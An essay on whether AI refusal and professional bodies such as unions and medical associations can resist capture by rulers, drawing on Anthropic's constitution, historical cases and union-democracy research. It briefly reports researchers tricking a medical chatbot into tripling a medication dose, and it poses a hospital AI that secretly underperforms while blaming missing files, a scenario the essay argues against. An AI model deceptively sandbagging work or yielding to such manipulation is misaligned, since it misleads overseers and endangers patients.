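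Longview Philanthropy asks what an AI should do with an order that is lawful in its own country but would concentrate power or make later lawbreaking easier. The German decree of April 1933 against "non-Aryan" doctors was an official act of the government, and an AI that simply followed the law would have enforced it. Deciding what the law requires can also be difficult in cases nobody foresaw. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, since both have to apply general rules to such cases. But judges often disagree, and a higher court can correct them, while copies of one model are likely to repeat the same mistake.

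In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its model Claude should behave. Its standard goes beyond legality, because laws may fail to prevent dangerous concentrations of power or may change to permit them. Like Longview, Anthropic worries that AI could let people seize power without the cooperation they have always needed. It therefore asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs require, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether the action is open or secret.

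However, Claude has fewer options than a human professional who objects to an order. The constitution tells it not to resist correction or retraining through Anthropic's legitimate processes. It also tells Claude, for now, to avoid reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, whereas a doctor who refuses an order can also call a journalist. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not all of its specialized ones.

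### One rule for every copy

The main objection to relying on AI to refuse is that its developer can change the rules for every copy at once. If one company's AI staffed every clinic, a ruler would only have to get that company to retrain it. Sometimes people can get around an AI's rules without retraining it. In early 2026, security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication, though Axios notes that the company's Utah pilot has additional safeguards.

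A government has already put this kind of pressure on a developer. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI reached a deal with the department within hours of Trump's order and said its contract had similar limits. The dispute was about contract terms, not Claude's training, but a government could press a company to change either.

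The case also shows how hard it is for one company to refuse effectively. As in the earlier calculation about doctors, a refusal fails if the ruler can get enough work from someone else. A ruler who can copy a model needs only one that is good enough and obeys. Anyone with the right skills can retrain an open-weight model, whose files are public, to stop refusing. AI refusal is therefore most useful when all the best models refuse the same things and the ruler cannot build or alter one.

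Uniform rules have an advantage too. Doctors can be pressured through threats to their families or their pay, but a model can't, and a good rule would hold in every clinic, including those where the doctors would have given in. Outsiders would need a way to notice if someone changed the rule. Longview suggests computing a digital fingerprint of a model's files and checking it against an independent registry. A mismatch would show that a hospital was running a different model from the one inspectors had tested, but the check would not show whether the tested model was any good, or whether its developer had changed its instructions without altering the files.

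### Open and hidden refusal

An AI can also refuse a request without admitting it. Suppose a hospital's AI objected to an order to give patients' records to the police. It could decline openly, or it could do the work badly and blame gaps in the files.

If the AI declined openly, the hospital could explain the purpose of the order, change it or give the work to a person. Staff could mistake a deliberate failure for a technical limit if the AI hid its objection.

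People have also resisted in secret, sometimes admirably. Jewish doctors in the occupied Netherlands declared many men unfit for labor camps, and hid what they were doing because open refusal was dangerous. But a professional body cannot rely on secret refusals, because members need to know that others are refusing too, and the public needs a chance to judge whether the refusals are right. An AI that secretly put less effort into causes it objected to could obstruct an elected government as easily as it could obstruct a tyrant. Anthropic's constitution prohibits Claude from secretly withholding effort but allows it to decline openly.

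### Which professional checks survive

Doctors lose the most influence where AI can do routine work without them. If Doctronic's pilot reached its final stage, a strike by Utah's doctors would disrupt the supply of blood pressure tablets less, at least until patients were due for their next consultation. A strike by anesthetists would still stop surgery. Professions that require manual work or physical presence will therefore keep this kind of influence longer than those that work mostly with documents.

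Licensing can survive automation, but only while the state wants it to, so it is a better check on companies than on governments. Malpractice suits are also a better check on companies, and they may become stronger if Utah treats whoever controls an autonomous system as a health care provider. They can punish a careless company, but they will not stop a government that orders the harm and that the courts support.

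Professionals will also be able to object publicly as long as they understand the work. The Utah board could explain what might go wrong with renewals because its members had handled them for decades. Hartzog and Silbey worry that AI erodes this expertise, and doctors who read only a monthly sample would have less of it.

The most promising check is a legal requirement that a person make certain decisions, with enough time and information to say no. This matters more when a doctor decides whether to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital or give the police a patient's records, or when a lawyer decides whether to defend someone the government wants in prison. Most prescription refills do not need this protection. A legislature could repeal the requirement, but only publicly, and medical and bar associations would have time to organize against it.

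## Which features resist capture and whether they would work against AI

A law that reserves a decision for doctors gives little protection unless doctors can still collectively refuse an order. Their ability to do so depends partly on what their association is like. Past takeovers suggest eight features that may help an association stay independent, and each has a rough equivalent when AI is involved.

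### Eight features compared

In this table, a body "held out" if its members could still act together against the ruler's wishes, even if it lost its legal status.

| Feature | Where it was present | Did the body hold out? | Equivalent with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the ruler cannot replace | Dutch doctors, Norwegian teachers, Polish workers, German doctors | All except the German doctors | Tasks that obedient AI cannot do well enough |
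| Independent money | German unions, Solidarity, Russian groups with foreign donors | Solidarity did; the German unions and Russian groups such as Memorial did not | AI that the association pays for itself |
| Contested internal elections | Turkey's national bar union, German Protestant churches, Russian unions in 1917 | The Turkish union did, the churches partly, the Russian unions not | Challengers who can reach members without the leaders' AI |
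| Regional branches that can act alone | Solidarity, the churches of Bavaria and Württemberg, the lawyers' chamber in Celle | All except the Celle chamber | Branches with their own records and their own choice of AI |
| Communication the ruler does not control | Dutch doctors, Norwegian teachers, Solidarity | Yes | Messages that no employer or AI supplier can read or filter |
| Allies abroad or in a church | Norwegian teachers, Solidarity, Russian groups with foreign donors | All except Russian groups such as Memorial | Allied associations and AI suppliers in other countries |
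| A written code that names what members must refuse | California anesthesiologists in 2006, the Confessing Church | Yes, on narrow points | Rules on what AI must refuse or leave to a person |
| Solidarity with the first group excluded | The Pastors' Emergency League and, briefly, the Celle chamber | The pastors did, the chamber did not | Members with safe jobs backing those whom AI could replace |

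Independent communication has the best record, but any group that refuses together needs some way to communicate. The fact that every successful group had one suggests that it is necessary, but not that it is enough. Being hard to replace was not enough either. German doctors were as essential as Dutch doctors, but their leaders did not want to refuse.

Money and elections have the weakest records of preventing capture. The German unions' bank gave the SA something to seize, and foreign donations gave the Russian government an excuse to label its critics as foreign agents. But Solidarity was already illegal, so foreign money could hardly make its legal position worse. Elections gave outsiders a way into the German churches and the Russian unions.

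Dutch medicine is a counterexample to the idea that resisting capture requires solidarity, because the profession resisted even after its leading journal had dropped its Jewish contributors. An association can therefore survive after abandoning some of its members, though it has then protected only the rest.

All this is weak evidence. Eight features that are either present or absent can combine in 256 ways, but the table covers only about a dozen bodies, roughly half of which faced the Nazis. The features also tend to occur together. For example, a union with strong branches usually has its own ways of passing on news. Anyone who already knows which bodies held out will more easily notice strengths in them. And none of these bodies faced a ruler with capable AI. The comparison can help in choosing what to ask about a union, but it can't show how much difference any one feature makes.

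AI could undermine some of these features long before it replaces anyone's work. Solidarity's regions could carry on without their national leaders, but if all of a union's branches kept their files in one AI system, closing a single account could stop them all. Private messages might also protect workers less than they used to. LabourStart lists a report that Amazon tracks union activity and uses AI to predict whether workers will join a union. An employer with a good prediction could act before the workers had messaged one another.

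### A legal monopoly helps both sides

A legal monopoly makes striking doctors harder to replace, but it also lets a ruler who captures the only licensing body control every doctor's right to work, as the Nazis did through their Reich chambers.

Control over hiring works in a similar way, even without a license. *Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) describes how dockworkers on the American West Coast used to plead for work each day. Employers took bribes and blacklisted union supporters. After a strike in 1934, the dockworkers' union, now the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), gained control of the hiring halls and shared out the work fairly. Members also met and talked at the halls every day.

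Whoever ran a hiring hall could punish any dockworker by withholding work. Some ILWU branches therefore limit how long dispatchers, the people who assign jobs, can serve. Newcomers, known as casuals, still cannot vote. If an AI system assigned the jobs, whoever could change its settings could punish workers as a corrupt dispatcher could, but in every port that used the system.

One partial solution is to separate licensing from representation, as England does for solicitors. A government that captured the solicitors' regulator would not automatically control the Law Society, which represents them. However, the separation also gives solicitors less say over their own profession's rules.

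### Michels and the drift toward rule by a few

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that associations lose their democracy from within, which he summarized as "Who says organization says oligarchy" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*). In his account, thousands of members cannot meet to settle every question, so they elect delegates. As the work becomes more technical, it favors trained officials, whose actions members find hard to judge. The officials then come to treat their posts as a right.

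According to Michels, two of the features in the table make this problem worse. He writes in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book, that members' direct control weakens as an organization gains a fuller treasury and a more widely read press. A ruler would find it harder to weaken a rich union by cutting off its funds, but the union's own members would also find it harder to govern.

Michels describes how early Italian farmworkers' leagues tried to limit their leaders' power. A leader needed four-fifths of the vote to be elected. Before bargaining over wages, the league's representative needed written authority signed by every member. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that any of them could learn to take over the job. Michels thought these rules could work only on a very small scale.

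AI might make some forms of member control practical in larger groups. A bus driver could ask a chatbot to explain the union's accounts, and 10,000 members could approve a bargaining position in a day. But if only the officers had an AI system that could search the union's files, their information advantage over the members would grow.

### Why the printers kept two parties

The best-known exception to Michels's rule was the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union in which two parties regularly competed for office. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman explained how the union sustained this competition. Lipset (1988) recalls that they surveyed ordinary printers, shop chairmen and party leaders in New York in the early 1950s. The main sample included only 434 men, but it showed that printers with similar backgrounds behaved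 differently in different kinds of workshop.

The two parties survived for several reasons. Printers were skilled and well educated, and union officers earned little more than they did. A president who lost an election could go back to printing without much loss of income, so he had less reason to cling to office. Printers also spent much of their free time together, in clubs and informal groups where a challenger could become known. This helped challengers compete with union leaders, who, according to *Union Democracy* (Strauss, 1991), usually control the union newspaper and can campaign almost full-time. Local branches ran their own affairs, and the larger ones gave the opposition a base that did not depend on the national leadership.

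It is hard to tell which of these mattered most. AcaWiki's summary, *Union democracy*, notes that the book relied almost entirely on comparing two factors at a time, so it could not measure how much each contributed. Lipset and his coauthors doubted that many other unions could copy the printers. Strauss found only one other true party system in the literature, in a 13,000-member branch of an Australian ironworkers' union.

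Strauss cites a 1989 study by Stratton, which found that even the printers' union had drifted toward rule by a few, partly because it had merged many small branches. A split between typographers and lower-status mailers also weakened the union.

A union can check a government without having two parties, however. *Union Democracy as a Foundation for a Participatory Society* (Langford, 2015) quotes Lipset and his coauthors as saying that even undemocratic associations support democracy "by acting as independent bases of power." One caucus controlled the United Auto Workers, a large union, for more than seventy years, according to ZNetwork's *No union democracy no union revitalization*. Members gained the right to elect top officers directly only after the union settled a criminal complaint with the US Justice Department in 2020. In this case, government intervention gave members more control,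 because they could then vote the caucus out.

Competition for office may matter less than whether members can overrule the people they elect. Harry Bridges, the ILWU's first president, faced an opponent in only two of his nineteen elections. But in 1950, when he wanted the union to stay in a left-wing international federation, members objected so strongly that their representatives voted 63 to 9 to leave. Langford also describes a study of 95 local unions of Canadian municipal workers, in which the closeness of elections did not correlate significantly with members' influence.

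An outside power that captures a union's president gains little if members can reject the deal she brings back.

### Five safeguards for associations that use AI

Unions have begun to write rules for their own use of AI. AMAPCEO's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Usage Policy* (2026) covers activists in a Canadian union, and CWU's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Applications and Data Protection* (2026) goes to every branch of a British union. Rules like these could include five safeguards against capture.

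The 400-member drivers' union could store its grievance files and membership list itself and send an AI supplier only what a task requires, though it would have to pay for storage, backups and security. Prospect partly took this approach in its Copilot trial. NZCTU, New Zealand's union federation, argues that workers own the data about themselves and must be able to correct and use it, though its argument is aimed mainly at employers. Vincent and colleagues suggest that associations could use federated tools, which let people use data jointly without putting it all in one place.

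But good records are also useful to whoever captures the institution, as the Culture Chamber's files were to the Nazis. So the drivers' union should delete old complaints it no longer needs, even though this would make it harder to spot a manager who has drawn complaints for years.

To be able to change supplier, the union could write 50 test questions, have an experienced officer approve the answers, and try them on a second company's AI twice a year. This would take some staff time and perhaps a second subscription. PCS could already switch the model behind its training chatbot. A second supplier would help if the first raised its prices or closed the union's account, but it would help less against a government that could give orders to both companies. A foreign supplier might solve that problem, but sending members' data abroad could break privacy law.

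**Unions could do some work without AI.** Some may decide to do everything without it, an option the TUC accepts. Others could keep a few jobs for people, such as contacting members before a strike. If 20 volunteers split five-minute calls to 400 drivers, each would spend an hour and 40 minutes on the phone and get to know 20 colleagues. If the union's AI accounts closed the next day, the volunteers would still know whom to call. They would need to practice making these calls regularly, though, or the list would soon be out of date. The CWU observes that AI is now common on members' own phones and laptops, so a rule against using it would also be hard to enforce.

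**Members who meet should decide on strikes and contracts.** ILWU members vote on strikes and contracts by secret ballot. The union's 1937 constitution also set a 15 percent threshold for a vote on removing an officer, which would be 60 people in the drivers' union. The UAW has also moved toward member votes. Labor Notes' *Direct Elections for Labor Leaders Make for More Militant Unions* lists votes since 2021 on how to elect officers, who they should be, whether to strike and whether to accept the resulting contracts.

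Meetings and ballots take time, and few members may come. Strauss describes a factory branch, based on ones he had studied, where average attendance was 3 percent. At that rate, 12 of the 400 drivers would attend. More members take part when the stakes are high. In the ILWU's dockworkers' division, turnout in union presidential elections was usually about 45 percent or less, but averaged 68 percent when the union faced an outside threat or a contest for the leadership.

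Voters are also easy to intimidate when the vote is open, as the lawyers of Celle found in 1933. To avoid this, members could argue in the same room but vote in secret. They can still make mistakes, as the dockworkers did in 1971 when they struck against Bridges's advice and stayed out for 134 days without getting the contract terms they wanted.

**The union could have its AI tools audited.** An outside expert could check whether they leave out or distort what members say. The union could also run a simple test itself by adding invented complaints to the real ones and checking whether the AI picks them up. Suppose the AI sorts members' replies by topic but misses one safety complaint in five. If the misses are independent, there is about an 89 percent chance that it would miss at least one of ten invented safety complaints, which would reveal the problem. The union would have to remove the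 invented complaints before counting the replies, and repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model.

A full audit requires funding as well as information from the supplier, and unions may struggle to get either. Ibison's *AI and countervailing power in the UK* reports on a 2024 workshop where people with trade union expertise said it was hard to raise significant funds. Participants also said that AI companies' secrecy held back every group trying to check the companies' power. UCU, a British union for university and college staff, demands that the data behind AI in education be transparent and auditable. That demand concerns employers' AI, but the union could apply the same standard to the AI it uses itself.

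An independent auditor may also avoid awkward findings. The UAW's Public Review Board hears members' appeals. Strauss credits it with protecting fair procedure in local branches, but adds that it has arguably avoided decisions that might threaten the national leaders.

### What happens when the work is automated

None of these safeguards keeps an employer or ruler dependent on the members' work. The printers had two parties, strong branches and close friendships, but still lost their power when newspapers could set type without them.

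For a while, the printers could refuse automation very effectively. Time's *Unions* describes how the *New York Post* tried to install a computer to speed up typesetting, but gave it up after the union demanded half the wage savings. This alarmed the journalists' union, whose own members would suffer if papers closed. In Boston University's *Can Important Unions Collapse and Disappear?* (2023), the business professor Jay Zagorsky warns that such demands can push companies to automate faster. The printers' union merged into the Communications Workers of America in 1987, according to CWA's *Printing, Publishing and Media Workers*.

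The dockworkers fared better. Shipping containers also eliminated much of their work, but Bridges saw the change coming, and the union signed agreements on it in 1960 and 1966. Its dockworkers' division shrank but stayed democratic. The hiring halls became more important for teaching newcomers about the union because people now worked in the same gang less often. The remaining workers could still stop a port. When employers locked them out in 2002, the George W. Bush administration obtained a court order to get them back to work.

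Good negotiating probably explains only part of the difference. Containers still needed crane operators, whereas computers could replace typesetters almost completely. A drivers' union might keep some influence if driverless buses still needed mechanics and people to deal with emergencies, but only if those workers were in the union and willing to strike.

Once AI can do its members' jobs, an institution can no longer resist capture by withholding irreplaceable work. Other features weaken too. Dues fall as members lose their jobs, and a code of conduct has less effect when AI carries out the order instead of a member, unless the AI follows a similar rule that the ruler cannot change. Private communication, foreign allies and solidarity can survive and would still help people warn the public or organize voters, but they would not let members stop services such as buses by striking.

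An association that expects its members' work to be automated has more bargaining power before that happens. The drivers could demand a contract that requires a person to decide every dismissal and gives the union access to the data the company uses. Once the company no longer needed drivers, it could refuse to renew the contract. A law with the same terms would last longer, provided the drivers and their allies could still influence the people who might repeal it.
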